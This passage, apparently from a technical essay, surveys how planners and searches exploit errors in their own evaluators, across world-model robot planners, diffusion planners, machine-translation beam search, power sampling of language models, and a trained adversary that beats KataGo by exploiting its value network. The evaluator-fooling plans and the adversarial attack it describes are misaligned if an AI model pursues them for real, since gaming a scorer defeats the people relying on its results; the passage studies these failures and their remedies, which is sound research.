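The repair that Tian and colleagues propose relies on a plan including its actions. Suppose a plan calls for a push of ten units, but the predicted images show the object moving only as far as a push of five would move it. One can notice this mismatch without knowing where the object will really end up.

Their "round-trip check" uses a small network that looks at two successive states and works out which action led from one to the other. The researchers train it on real recordings and apply it to the states that the world model predicts. The planner then minimises

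predicted cost + weight × mismatch between planned and inferred actions.

The three world models predict one state for every five actions. Two states that far apart are enough to estimate roughly how far the agent moved in total, but not how it divided the movement among the five steps. The check therefore compares only the sum of each group of five actions. An older version, which tries to infer each action separately, did worse on all three main tasks because it penalises good plans for details that can't be inferred from the states.

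Without replanning, the check raised the success of the cross-entropy method from 39% to 76% on Wall, from 64% to 79% on Cube and from 77% to 81% on TwoRoom. It raised the success of MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall from 56% to 94%. The check did not require retraining the world model or correcting the faulty labels. Where the planner already rarely lost a problem, the check did not significantly improve success and sometimes reduced it, as on PushT with JEPA-WM, where success fell from 67% to 52%.

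Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, describe a possible weakness in such checks. They trained one network to infer actions from real changes of state and another to infer them from predicted changes, then tested each on both. In some world models, actions were easy to infer from the predictions, but the rule for doing so failed on real changes. Because the world model receives the action as an input, its prediction can contain a trace of the action that is absent from the real change. Tian and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training on real recordings, but their check can still only establish that a plan and its prediction agree, and both can be wrong.

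A planner that searches long enough may find such cases. On Wall, doubling the search from 30 to 60 rounds lowered success with the check from 76% to 65%, but on Cube, success rose from 79% to 82%. The check adds a second evaluator with different errors, which makes plans that fool the evaluation rarer but still possible.

### Ensembles and replanning

An ensemble is a group of world models trained separately on the same task. Where they have had enough training data, their predictions tend to agree, so a planner can treat disagreement as a warning sign and penalise plans that cause it. On Wall, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors, which raised success from 39% to 61%, a smaller improvement than the round-trip check achieved. One likely reason is that models trained on the same faulty labels make the same mistakes and so don't disagree.

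The runner that Boney and colleagues tested already had an ensemble as its world model, but the gradient planner still failed completely until they added the denoising penalty.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Plan To Predict*, object that an ensemble measures uncertainty only after the model has made a doubtful prediction, when the imagined trajectory may already have entered a region unfamiliar to the model. They instead train the model to keep its total error low over many steps under the agent's current behaviour, which penalises predictions that are good for the next step but lead into unfamiliar regions. In their tests on simulated bodies, agents trained this way did better than those using earlier methods.

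Replanning is the simplest defence. The agent carries out part of its plan, looks at the result, and plans again from its new position. Tian and colleagues found that two plans in succession solved 88% of the Wall problems, even without the check. But this standard procedure also stops each search after ten rounds, just before the plans begin to get worse, so replanning isn't the only reason for that result. On Cube, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%, and adding the check raised it to 81%.

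Boney and colleagues found that replanning can worsen exploitation of the model's errors. To save time, a planner usually starts each new search from its existing plan, so that plan goes through far more rounds of optimisation than a single search would give it. Replanning also helps only if the agent can recover from its first steps. Those steps may reveal that the plan was bad but leave the agent unable to change course.

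### Agents that keep learning

For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the agent plays the real game, records what happens, retrains its simulator on the recordings, retrains its controller in the simulator, and starts again. The runner that learned from scratch used a similar loop, retraining after each episode. If the planner exploits an error in the model and the plan fails, the failure becomes training data, and the model should stop making that error.

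Another way to defend the shared model is to keep training it on new data from wherever the planner goes, so the planner doesn't have to stay close to old data. MuZero does this, but a world model that stops learning before planning begins, as in the tests on Wall and Cube, never gets this correction.

The disappointing results of online retraining on PushT and Wall are only weak evidence against the defence. In the first version of *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, the model trained for a single pass on a few hundred to a few thousand of the planner's proposals. Agents like MuZero collect and learn from new experience throughout a training run of 100,000 steps or more, and retraining might work better if it also continued for many rounds.

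Each round also changes the planner, however, and the new planner visits new states. Wu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the predicted return can then be from the real one:

gap ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² × [(2 − γ) × policy shift + (1 − γ) × accumulated model error].

Here R is the largest possible reward per step, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The policy shift is the largest change in any state in how the agent chooses actions since it collected its data. The accumulated model error is the sum of the prediction errors along the imagined course of events, with later errors weighted less.

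The formula gives a precise reason to change behaviour slowly and retrain often, but it is a weak guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and R and γ is 0.99, the return cannot exceed 100R, but the formula's first term alone exceeds that once the policy shift is above about 0.5%. Wu and colleagues found that controlling the model error was enough in practice.

The agent also has to fail before its model can be corrected. If a planner can reach forty errors in the model and each failure repairs one, the agent must fail forty times to repair them all. Those failures are harmless in Doom but unacceptable in a chemical plant. The records used for correction must also be accurate. When Tian and colleagues trained the Wall model further on the original faulty labels, its success rate reached only 42%, compared with 84% on the same problems with corrected labels.

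Another difficulty is that an agent that learns from its own behaviour learns mostly about that behaviour. Lambert and colleagues found that world models trained on data from an agent's own attempts to balance the pole predicted the rest of the task poorly. Models trained only on data very close to the best known solution led to worse control, because small disturbances took the agent into states that the data didn't cover.

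Ha and Schmidhuber suggest rewarding the agent for reaching states that its simulator predicts badly, to help improve the simulator. Boney and colleagues instead penalize plans that enter unfamiliar states. Seeking out such states exposes the simulator's errors sooner, but the agent suffers the consequences. Avoiding them is safer in the short term but leaves errors that the planner may reach later, when it searches longer or has a new goal.

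## Planning by sampling trajectories from a diffusion model

The planner Diffuser has a learned distribution of plans, unlike the robot planners tested on Wall and Cube. It learns from recorded trajectories (whole sequences of states and actions) and plans by generating new ones. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) explain that they designed it this way because planners exploit learned models by finding adversarial examples. Diffuser is therefore the closest practical implementation of the idea behind the statistical argument for a shared model.

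*Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (Janner, 2023) describes an earlier model that predicted long sequences accurately but was still limited by the search algorithm used with it. The next step was to build planning into the model, so that sampling from it became nearly the same as planning.

### How Diffuser plans

Diffuser treats a trajectory as a table with one column for each moment, listing the robot's state and action. During training, it learns to remove random noise from recorded trajectories, as an image generator learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a plan, it proceeds as follows:

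1. It fills the table with random noise.
2. The diffusion model removes a little noise from every column at once. Each pass compares only neighbouring moments, but many passes make the whole plan coherent.
3. A return predictor estimates how much reward the plan will earn, and the planner shifts the plan slightly in the direction that raises this estimate. This shift is called guidance.
4. The planner overwrites the first state with the robot's actual state.
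5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains, which takes 20 passes for simulated walking and 100 for stacking blocks.
6. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again.

The aim is to draw each trajectory with a probability proportional to

p(trajectory) × h(trajectory),

where p measures how typical the trajectory is of the recordings and h how desirable it is. When the task is to earn reward, h is the exponential of the predicted return, which gives the tilted distribution described for image generators. When the task is to reach a goal, h rules out every trajectory that doesn't start and end in the right places. The planner then fixes those two states and lets the diffusion model fill in the rest.

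A setting called the guide scale multiplies the shift in step 3. At zero, the planner imitates the recordings. Raising the scale gives more weight to the predicted return and less to typical behaviour.

### What the planner and the evaluator share

Diffuser's world model is also its planner, because one network predicts the states and proposes the actions. The return predictor is a separate network, but it learns from the same trajectories. Diffuser therefore tests whether training on the same data keeps an evaluator from being fooled, but provides little evidence about sharing a network. The maze tasks have no learned evaluator, because the designers supply the goal. In those tasks, the risk is that the diffusion model will generate a path that the robot can't follow.

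Later planners share even less. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and tested more than 6,000 diffusion models. They compared planners that generate states and actions together with planners that generate only states and leave the actions to a second network. The two designs did about equally well in simple mazes, but the divided design did much better with a robot arm in a kitchen and a four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze). If plans were realistic because one network generated everything, the divided design should have done worse.

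### The original results

Janner and colleagues tested Diffuser on tasks where a planner learns only from recordings. A score of 100 means performance equal to a reference expert's or, for block stacking, a perfectly executed stack.

| Task | Diffuser | Best other method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes with a fixed goal | 119.5 | 47.0 |
| Mazes with a new goal each time | 129.4 | 21.5 |
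| Stacking blocks | 54.4 | 8.1 |
| Simulated walking and running | 77.5 | 78.9 |

The maze results are weaker evidence about adversarial plans than they appear. MPPI, a rival planner that averages many action sequences, used the true rules of motion, so it had no model errors to exploit. Its average score in mazes with a fixed goal was still only 16.2, so much of Diffuser's advantage there must come from its ability to find long routes.

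In a more direct test, Janner and colleagues put Diffuser's own model inside conventional planners such as MPPI, and the combination did no better than random. Only the planning method had changed, so the result supports the view that sampling plans from the model matters more than sharing the model with the evaluator. However, they report this in one sentence without scores, and they don't say whether the planners found plans that fooled the model or failed to find good ones.

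Diffuser can also combine pieces of different recordings. After training only on straight paths, it generated V-shaped ones by switching from one path to another where they crossed. Combining pieces lets it make plans that nobody recorded, but the training data therefore constrain each stretch of a plan more tightly than the plan as a whole. Tian and colleagues' planner exploited a similar freedom on Cube.

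### Plans that pass through walls

Some of Diffuser's maze plans go straight through a wall. To detect such plans, Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, proposed the "restoration gap". They add noise to a finished plan, have the diffusion model remove it, and measure how far the restored plan is from the original:

restoration gap = average of ‖plan − restored plan‖,

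where the average is over several random draws of noise. The model should restore a feasible plan to something close to the original, because it has learned many similar stretches of path. It should pull a plan that crosses a wall towards a route it knows, which leaves a large gap. In a large maze, plans that crossed walls did have larger gaps, and plans with larger gaps scored worse when executed.

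Lee and colleagues also prove that a suitable threshold makes it rare to reject good plans or accept bad ones. The proof assumes that the diffusion model's pull towards familiar behaviour stays below some limit for every good plan and exceeds that limit by a wide margin for every bad one. The proof doesn't cover bad plans that the model wrongly treats as familiar, because they break this assumption.

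They then trained a network to predict the gap and added it to the guidance, so that the guidance favors plans with a high return and a small gap. The score in the large maze rose from 123.5 to 135.4, and the average for block stacking rose from 48.8 to 58.2.

But the planner also exploited the gap predictor. As Lee and colleagues increased the planning budget, the planner began to produce adversarial plans and its performance fell. Boney and colleagues had suspected that a planner could exploit any network that measures familiarity, and this result supports them. Lee and colleagues then added a further penalty for plans whose predicted gap depends heavily on a few isolated moments, since a real fault usually involves several moments in a row. Every penalty strength they tried worked better than none, and the score in the large maze reached 143.9.

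### How guidance pushes plans away from the data

Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, trace many infeasible plans to the guidance. Halfway through the process, a noisy plan could still become any of several finished plans. To sample correctly from p × h, the planner should guide it by

log(average of exp(return)),

taken over those possible endings. The usual training method instead produces a predictor of the average return.

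The difference can reverse a choice between plans. Suppose one noisy plan is equally likely to end with a return of 0 or 10, while another is certain to end with 6. The second plan has the higher average return, 6 against 5, but the correct formula scores the first higher, 9.3 against 6, because it gives more weight to very good endings. A perfectly trained return predictor can therefore still steer the planner wrongly. Lee and Choi prove that for some noisy plans the resulting error in the guidance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of values in the plan, so the risk is greatest for long plans for complicated robots.

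After each guided step, the repair finds the recorded trajectories most similar to the emerging plan, adds as much noise to them as the plan still contains, and removes any part of the plan that doesn't lie along the main directions in which those trajectories vary. This raised Diffuser's score from 123.0 to 151.9 in the large maze and from 13.3 to 34.2 in AntMaze. It also raised the AntMaze score of a two-level planner, which first chooses intermediate goals, from 55.3 to 86.7. Staying closer to the data raised the real return, so some of the original plans' departures from the data had not improved it.

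Guidance can't explain every wall crossing, though. In one of Lee and Choi's tests, Diffuser received only a start and a goal, with no predicted return to follow, and still planned some paths through walls. Lee and Choi counted a start-goal pair as a failure if any sampled plan crossed a wall, so their failure rate doesn't show how often a planner would choose such a plan. But an evaluator that rewards early arrival could well score it higher, since a path through a wall is often shorter.

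*Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) describes how safety guidance that pushes a plan strongly away from obstacles can produce one that avoids them locally but requires movements the robot can't make. The best guide scale varies between tasks. Janner and colleagues used 0.1 for nearly everything, but needed 0.0001 for one set of recordings of a hopping robot.

### Choosing among unguided plans

A planner can avoid these problems by using best-of-n, which draws many plans without guidance and lets a critic trained on the same recordings choose the best. Lu and colleagues found that this did better overall than guidance, except in the kitchen, where it did slightly worse than a method that gives the desired return to the diffusion model as an input. Most of the kitchen recordings show mediocre behaviour, while the maze recordings include many nearly perfect runs. Lu and colleagues suggest that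 plain sampling works best when the data already contain enough good examples.

Drawing more plans eventually hurts performance. Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of candidates in a large maze. With one candidate, the planner often missed the good routes. With 500 or 5,000, it tended to choose plans that were unlike the recordings and that the critic had scored too highly. Actual performance also suffered in their wider tests when the planner considered too many candidates.

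This is a clear failure of a setup that looks safe, in which every proposal is a sample from the diffusion model and the critic learned from the same data as that model. A diffusion model only approximates the recordings it was trained on, so a small share of its samples are unlike any of them. Choosing the best of 5,000 samples applies about 12 bits of selection, close to the 13 bits in Foster's bet about faces, which was enough to find these unusual samples.

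Ki and colleagues mention a softer rule that picks a candidate at random, favouring those with high scores. It reduces the problem but adds another setting to tune. Their own method trains a small network to start plans from random noise that leads to high scores, with a penalty on the KL divergence between the network's noise distribution and the ordinary one. If each starting noise leads to a different plan, this divergence equals the one between the resulting distributions of plans, so the penalty also limits drift in the plans.

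The method needs only one plan per decision. It scored an average of 83.4 in AntMaze and 81.3 in the kitchen, compared with 79.9 and 74.8 for best-of-n on the same planner. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that the exact match between noise and plans does not hold in practice, because the planner uses too few denoising steps. They also had to try penalty strengths from 0.001 to 50.

### Searching a tree of partial plans

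Sampling plans independently is also wasteful, because it discards an entire plan that begins well but ends badly. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) divides a plan into a few long pieces and searches over them. In each round, the program picks a promising beginning and generates the next piece with one of several guidance levels. It then quickly sketches the rest of the plan, scores the result, and uses the score to decide which beginnings to extend next.

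They tested this on simulated mazes by executing the plans. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

| Planner | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guided plan from Diffuser | 58 | 44 | 0 |
| Best of many plans from Diffuser | 60 | 34 | 4 |
| Diffuser with the start and goal fixed | 84 | 94 | 30 |
| Tree search | 100 | 98 | 100 |

The third row shows that fixing the goal alone accounts for most of the improvement in the large maze. In the giant maze, only tree search succeeds reliably. If a plan has five pieces and each comes out well one time in ten, only one plan in 100,000 will be good throughout. A search that could check each piece separately would need about 50 samples. The same arithmetic applies to errors, so tree search could also assemble a plan that fools the evaluator and that independent sampling would almost never produce.

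More search didn't noticeably produce plans that fooled the evaluator here, because real success rose along with scores. This is probably due to the evaluator, which Yoon and colleagues wrote by hand. It rewards reaching the goal early and penalises physically impossible jumps. In a task with a robot arm and several cubes, a plan scores zero if it moves two cubes at once or leaves one hanging in the air. These rules prevent the most obvious kinds of invalid plan from scoring well. Ki and colleagues relied on a learned critic instead, and found that more search did harm. None of these studies ran the same tree search with both kinds of evaluator, which would test this explanation directly.

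Yoon and colleagues also varied the guidance levels available to the search. In the large maze, the success rate was 44% with levels from 0 to 0.1, 98% with levels from 0 to 2, 80% with levels from 4 to 8, and 100% with levels from 0.1 to 100. With a reliable evaluator, the search could evidently try extreme guidance and discard bad results.

Other recent work makes such searches faster or more flexible. *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (2025) runs the search in parallel and plans over coarser trajectories. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) combines varied samples with guided trajectory segments, and notes that maximizing the guide's score may require trajectories from outside the training distribution. *ChronoForest* (2026) guides only the endpoints of a plan's segments, and the diffusion model generates the path between them.

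### How far a planner can improve on its data

The walking and running tests give an idea of how much improvement sampling allows. They use three kinds of recordings, and the table averages scores over three simulated bodies.

| Recordings | Plain imitation | Diffuser |
|---|---|---|
| A half-trained controller | 56.9 | 65.6 |
| Everything recorded while training that controller | 26.9 | 67.3 |
| The half-trained controller and an expert | 71.7 | 99.7 |

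Diffuser gains most when the recordings contain both good and bad behaviour, because it can favour the good. When all the recorded behaviour is mediocre, it gains about nine points, nearly all on one of the three bodies.

MOPO, a less cautious method that trains a controller inside a learned simulator, scored higher than Diffuser on one of the nine combinations of body and recordings (53.1 to 37.7). It scored lower than Diffuser on the other eight, including one where it scored 17.8 and plain imitation scored 75.3.

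Planning is harder still when reaching the goal takes longer than any recorded trajectory. For medium mazes with goals more than 200 steps away, Yoon and colleagues trained planners on trajectories of 100 steps. With replanning, tree search still succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 76% for Diffuser. In the large maze, tree search succeeded only 20% of the time and Diffuser 34%. When Lee and Choi steered Diffuser towards rare kinds of path, it found shortcuts that ordinary sampling had missed, but it also produced more infeasible plans. Their repair method then reduced the number of infeasible plans.

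A simple calculation shows why rare plans are hard to get safely. Suppose a share g of the model's samples are good enough for the task, a share e fool the evaluator, and the fooling plans outscore all others. Best-of-n succeeds if it draws at least one good plan and no fooling ones, which has the probability

(1 − e)ⁿ − (1 − e − g)ⁿ.

If one sample in 10,000 fools the evaluator, the best results are as follows:

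| How rare a good enough plan is | Best number of samples | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,400 | 72% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 25% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,500 | 3.5% |

A planner can therefore improve much on typical behaviour as long as good plans are much more common than fooling ones. Once good and fooling plans are about equally rare, the planner fails three times out of four even with the best number of samples, and drawing more makes it fail more often. These figures also assume that someone knows when to stop sampling. The critic's scores can't be used to decide this, because the best score keeps rising after the real results have begun to get worse.

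## Translation systems that search for their own most probable sentence

In the diffusion planners, one network proposed plans and a separate critic scored them. A neural translation system needs no critic because it can draw translations at random from its own probabilities and rank them by the same probabilities. Its planner and evaluator share about as much as they can, so any difference in results between a light search and a heavy one comes from the search alone.

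### How the system scores and searches

A translation model reads a source sentence and predicts the translation one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and to a marker that ends the sentence. The score of a translation is the sum

log P(first token) + log P(second token, given the first) + … + log P(end marker, given all the tokens).

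Every term is negative, so each extra token lowers the score. An empty translation has only one term, for the end marker.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most systems therefore use beam search, as one of the image generators did. At each step, beam search adds one token to every unfinished translation and keeps the n highest-scoring results, where n is the beam width. It stops when the top result is finished. With a beam width of 1, the search is "greedy" and takes the most likely token at each step.

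Wider beams find translations with higher scores, and in older statistical systems those translations were usually better too. But when Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested neural systems on eight language pairs in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, in almost every case quality fell once the beam passed a certain width, which ranged from 4 (Czech to English) to about 30 (English to Romanian). The main reason was that wider beams gave shorter translations. Dividing each score by the translation's length improved the best result for five of the eight pairs, but quality still fell at large widths.

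Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, widened the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by more than 20 points, and 37.3% of its translations were empty.

### Searching every possible translation

Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the translation the model scores highest. Because each extra token lowers the score, a search can abandon a partial translation as soon as it scores below the best finished one found so far. This makes exact search possible, though too slow for everyday use. They ran the search on 2,169 English sentences from a standard test of translation into German.

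| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the top-scoring translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model gave its highest score to an empty translation for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Three other models had lower rates, from 25.8% for the best of them to 47.7%.

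Beam search had worked well because it usually failed to find the model's most probable sentence. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude, with some dismay, that these systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors". Practitioners had already adapted to this. According to *Salute the Classic* (2024), a study of translation with large language models, they commonly use beam widths of 4 or 5. Foster expected a reflective agent to limit its own search in a similar way, but in these translation systems people set the limit after comparing the output with human translations.

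### A small error in the model

The search returns empty translations partly because the model gives them too much probability. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives the example of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The paper's translation model gives the empty translation a probability of about 1 in 2,700, and "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people" a probability of about 1 in 15,000. A human translator would almost never leave the headline blank.

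Researchers have proposed several explanations for such errors. Murray and Chiang argue that a model that predicts one token at a time has difficulty estimating how much probability to reserve for the rest of a long translation. Faulty training data also contribute. Some datasets contain "translations" that merely copy the source sentence, and models trained on them copy more often as the beam widens. Other research has found that search with a wide beam often selects a translation with an unlikely beginning, which a narrower beam would have dropped, followed by tokens to which the model assigns probabilities close to one.

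### Most probable is not the same as typical

The other cause would operate even if the model's probabilities were exactly right. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads, so one of them comes up 8% of the time, and the number of heads is between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time. The chance of 100 heads is less than 1 in 10²², so a search for the most probable sequence finds one that practically never occurs.

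Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, made the same point about language models in the discussion of Turner's essays. His example was using GPT-3 to write a 600-token essay in praise of a company. He expected sampling to give mostly reasonable essays, but thought a search for the most probable essay might return "good good good good" to the end. He explained that a long run of one word is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's probabilities there may be badly wrong. He added that even a perfect model might score the repetition highest, because the probability of natural essays is divided among vastly more of them.

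Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a natural essay is 600 tokens long and has four equally likely next tokens at every step. This gives about 10³⁶¹ natural essays, each with a probability of about 10⁻³⁶¹. Suppose the model also starts repeating "good" in only one in a trillion essays, and each repetition leads to another 90% of the time. The fully repetitive essay then has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹. Nobody would ever see it by sampling, but it is more than 10³⁰⁰ times as probable as any natural essay.

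The two causes reinforce each other. Yoshida and colleagues imagine training data in which some examples are bad, each drawn at random from the same ten bad outputs. If a sentence has 20 good translations, a bad output becomes the most probable one only when bad examples make up more than a third of the data. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, a share of 1 in 10²⁹ is enough. In their translation model, the probability of an empty translation fell as the source sentence got longer, but much more slowly than the probability of any single good translation.

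Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, tested this explanation by using the same kind of network for translation and grammar correction. A faulty sentence usually has few good corrections, and the grammar model gave its top correction 40% of the probability on average. Its quality levelled off at a beam width of about 10 and did not fall at larger widths, where the search always found the top-scoring correction. The translation models got worse beyond a width of 4. Most plans can be carried out in many equally good ways, so planning is more like translation than grammar correction in this respect.

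### Sampling and agreement between samples

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute most of the problems to the search. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from the model. These samples matched human translations fairly well in length, vocabulary and word order, and did so more closely than beam search output. Depending on the languages and the test, between 3% and 33% of sentences had at least one empty sample, but those sentences averaged only about one empty translation per 1,000 samples.

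This supports the statistical argument for a shared model, since sampling rarely lands in the blind spot. But a single sampled translation isn't very good. The table gives scores on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations, averaged over both translation directions.

| Languages | Beam search | One random sample | Best-agreeing of 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| German and English | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 |
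| Nepali or Sinhala and English | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 |

The last column uses minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws 30 translations, compares each with all the others, and keeps the one most similar to the rest on average. An empty translation loses because it resembles none of the others. The model still generates all the translations, but the method no longer scores them by their probability.

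Sampling would not prevent empty translations if the system then chose the most probable sample. For the headline about Thailand, a single random sample is empty about 0.04% of the time, the most probable of 30 samples 1% of the time, and the most probable of 10,000 samples 97% of the time. In Foster's bet about faces, 10,000 samples seemed safe with two separate models, but here they would almost certainly produce a failure, even though one model both generates and scores the candidates and every candidate is an ordinary sample from it.

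### Fixing the length

A different remedy is to search for the most probable translation of a fixed length. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact searches of this kind for lengths up to 12 tokens. The results were nearly always fluent and relevant as long as the length allowed a complete sentence. The most probable 12-token translation of the headline was the sentence about the tourist zone. They found the same with a model that writes short stories.

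Stahlberg and Byrne also found that exact search did not reduce translation quality once the length was right. When they restricted it to the length that beam search had chosen, both methods scored 37.0 BLEU on the roughly half of sentences for which exact search finished in time. When they used the length of the human translation instead, exact search scored 37.9.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to search hard with a shared model, but it depends on knowing what the model gets wrong. When Stahlberg and Byrne banned translations a quarter of the source's length or shorter, many of the most probable remaining translations were still less than half as long as the source. Murray and Chiang instead added a reward for each word and tuned its size. This recovered 22 BLEU points at a beam width of 1,000, but the result was still slightly worse than with their best narrower beam.

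### Large language models

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on three 7-billion-parameter language models, using 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, the most probable response was empty 70.7% of the time. For Alpaca and Guanaco, versions of LLaMA trained on examples in which the user always gets an answer, the rates were 16% and 7.7%. When LLaMA's most probable response wasn't empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer.

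The larger models had other faults. LLaMA's top response often repeated the instruction, and Alpaca's top response to 46 instructions was a placeholder meaning "no output". A repeated instruction can be as long as a real answer, so fixing the length wouldn't exclude it. The researchers instead trained a classifier to steer LLaMA's beam search away from poor responses. Human raters preferred the steered response 55% of the time and the ordinary one 31%.

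Evidence on wider beams is mixed. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports that wider beams still lower quality in a multilingual system, largely because more of the output is in the wrong language. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) tested the language model Command R on requests to answer in a different language from the prompt. For languages outside the Indo-European family, the score for answering in the right language fell from 73.9 with greedy search to 65.6 with a beam width of 10. But *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) found that a beam width of 7 helped translation into roughly half of 124 target languages, and *Salute the Classic* concludes that the beam-search problem may not apply to large language models.

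### How much search the model can withstand

Recent work varies the strength of the search smoothly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, try to sample answers in proportion to

P(answer)^α,

where α is at least 1. This is the tilted distribution again, with the model's own log-probability as the score. At α = 1 it is ordinary sampling, and as α grows it approaches a search for the single most probable answer. Without any further training, their method matched and sometimes beat a model trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Within limits, then, the answers a model finds more probable also tend to be better.

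Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that power sampling methods don't reach their target distribution. They therefore trained models to match it closely at α = 4. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 73.1% to 78.4% for a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions, but the base version, without instruction training, gave answers that were far too short. The cruder methods had avoided this only because they fell short of their target, as beam search had in translation.

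Sharpening a model's probabilities a little can improve its translations, but sharpening them a lot can make them worse. Suppose a sentence has 1,000 good translations with a probability of 0.09% each, and 10,000 clumsy ones that share 9.8% equally. The empty translation has the remaining 0.2%.

| α | Chance of a good translation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 99.4% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 8 | 63% |
| 16 | 0.3% |

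Sharpening first removes the clumsy translations, which are individually less probable than the good ones. Further sharpening favours the empty translation, which is more probable than any single good one. The planner and evaluator are identical in every row, so sharing a model protects the system only while the search is weak or something else restricts it to typical outputs. Someone who tested only the first three rows would think the system was reliable.

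Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, prove a general rule for when more sharpening helps. If A is the chance of a correct answer, then

rate of change of A as α grows = A(1 − A) × (average log-probability of correct answers − average log-probability of wrong answers),

with both averages taken over the sharpened distribution. At very large α, all that matters is whether the most probable correct answer beats the most probable wrong one. On 20 mathematics questions, Xiao and colleagues found that α = 2 was the best single setting, but one question needed α = 16 and others did best somewhere in between.

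As with the diffusion planners' critic, the model's own score can't show when to stop. Xiao and colleagues therefore adjust α for each question according to how closely the sampled answers agree, which did better than any fixed setting they compared it with. But agreement is only a substitute for correctness, and it can mislead when the model makes the same mistake in most of its samples.

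## Go programs, their own search and an outside opponent

The translation models produced their worst outputs when their own search became too thorough. In Go, researchers have compared a program's own search with an outside opponent trained to beat it. Both the search and the opponent test the same evaluator.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

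### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, a free program that plays far better than most professionals, uses one neural network as both planner and evaluator. The network has a policy output, which gives each possible next move a probability, and a value output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. A tree search combines them:

1. Starting from the current position, the search follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
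2. The network gives that position a value and suggests moves from it.
3. The search updates the average value of every move along the way.
4. It repeats these steps until it has used up its budget, which programmers count in "visits", and then usually plays the move it has visited most.

In step 1, the most promising move is the one with the highest

average value below the move + c × (policy probability) × √(visits to all moves from here) / (1 + visits to this move).

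The second term is a bonus like the one in MuZero's search. On the opponent's turns, the search reverses the rule and follows the move that looks worst for KataGo, so the same network also determines which threats the search examines.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its value output learns to predict who wins, and its policy output learns to predict which moves the search will choose. The policy can therefore inherit the value output's errors, as MuZero's can.

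Unlike MuZero, KataGo doesn't have to learn what its moves do. It uses the rules of Go to compute exactly which position follows each move and who has won a finished game. Only its network's evaluations of unfinished positions can be wrong. A bad plan from KataGo therefore can't come from wrongly predicting the result of a move, though wrong predictions could explain the robot planners' bad plans.

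### Training an opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and read its outputs, but had no access to its weights. It started as a small network with random weights and learned much as KataGo does, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest version, which was given more and more search.

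The first attacker beat KataGo, playing without search, in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value output always put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of them. After the researchers added a rule against passing early, the attacker lost all 1,600 games against the repaired program.

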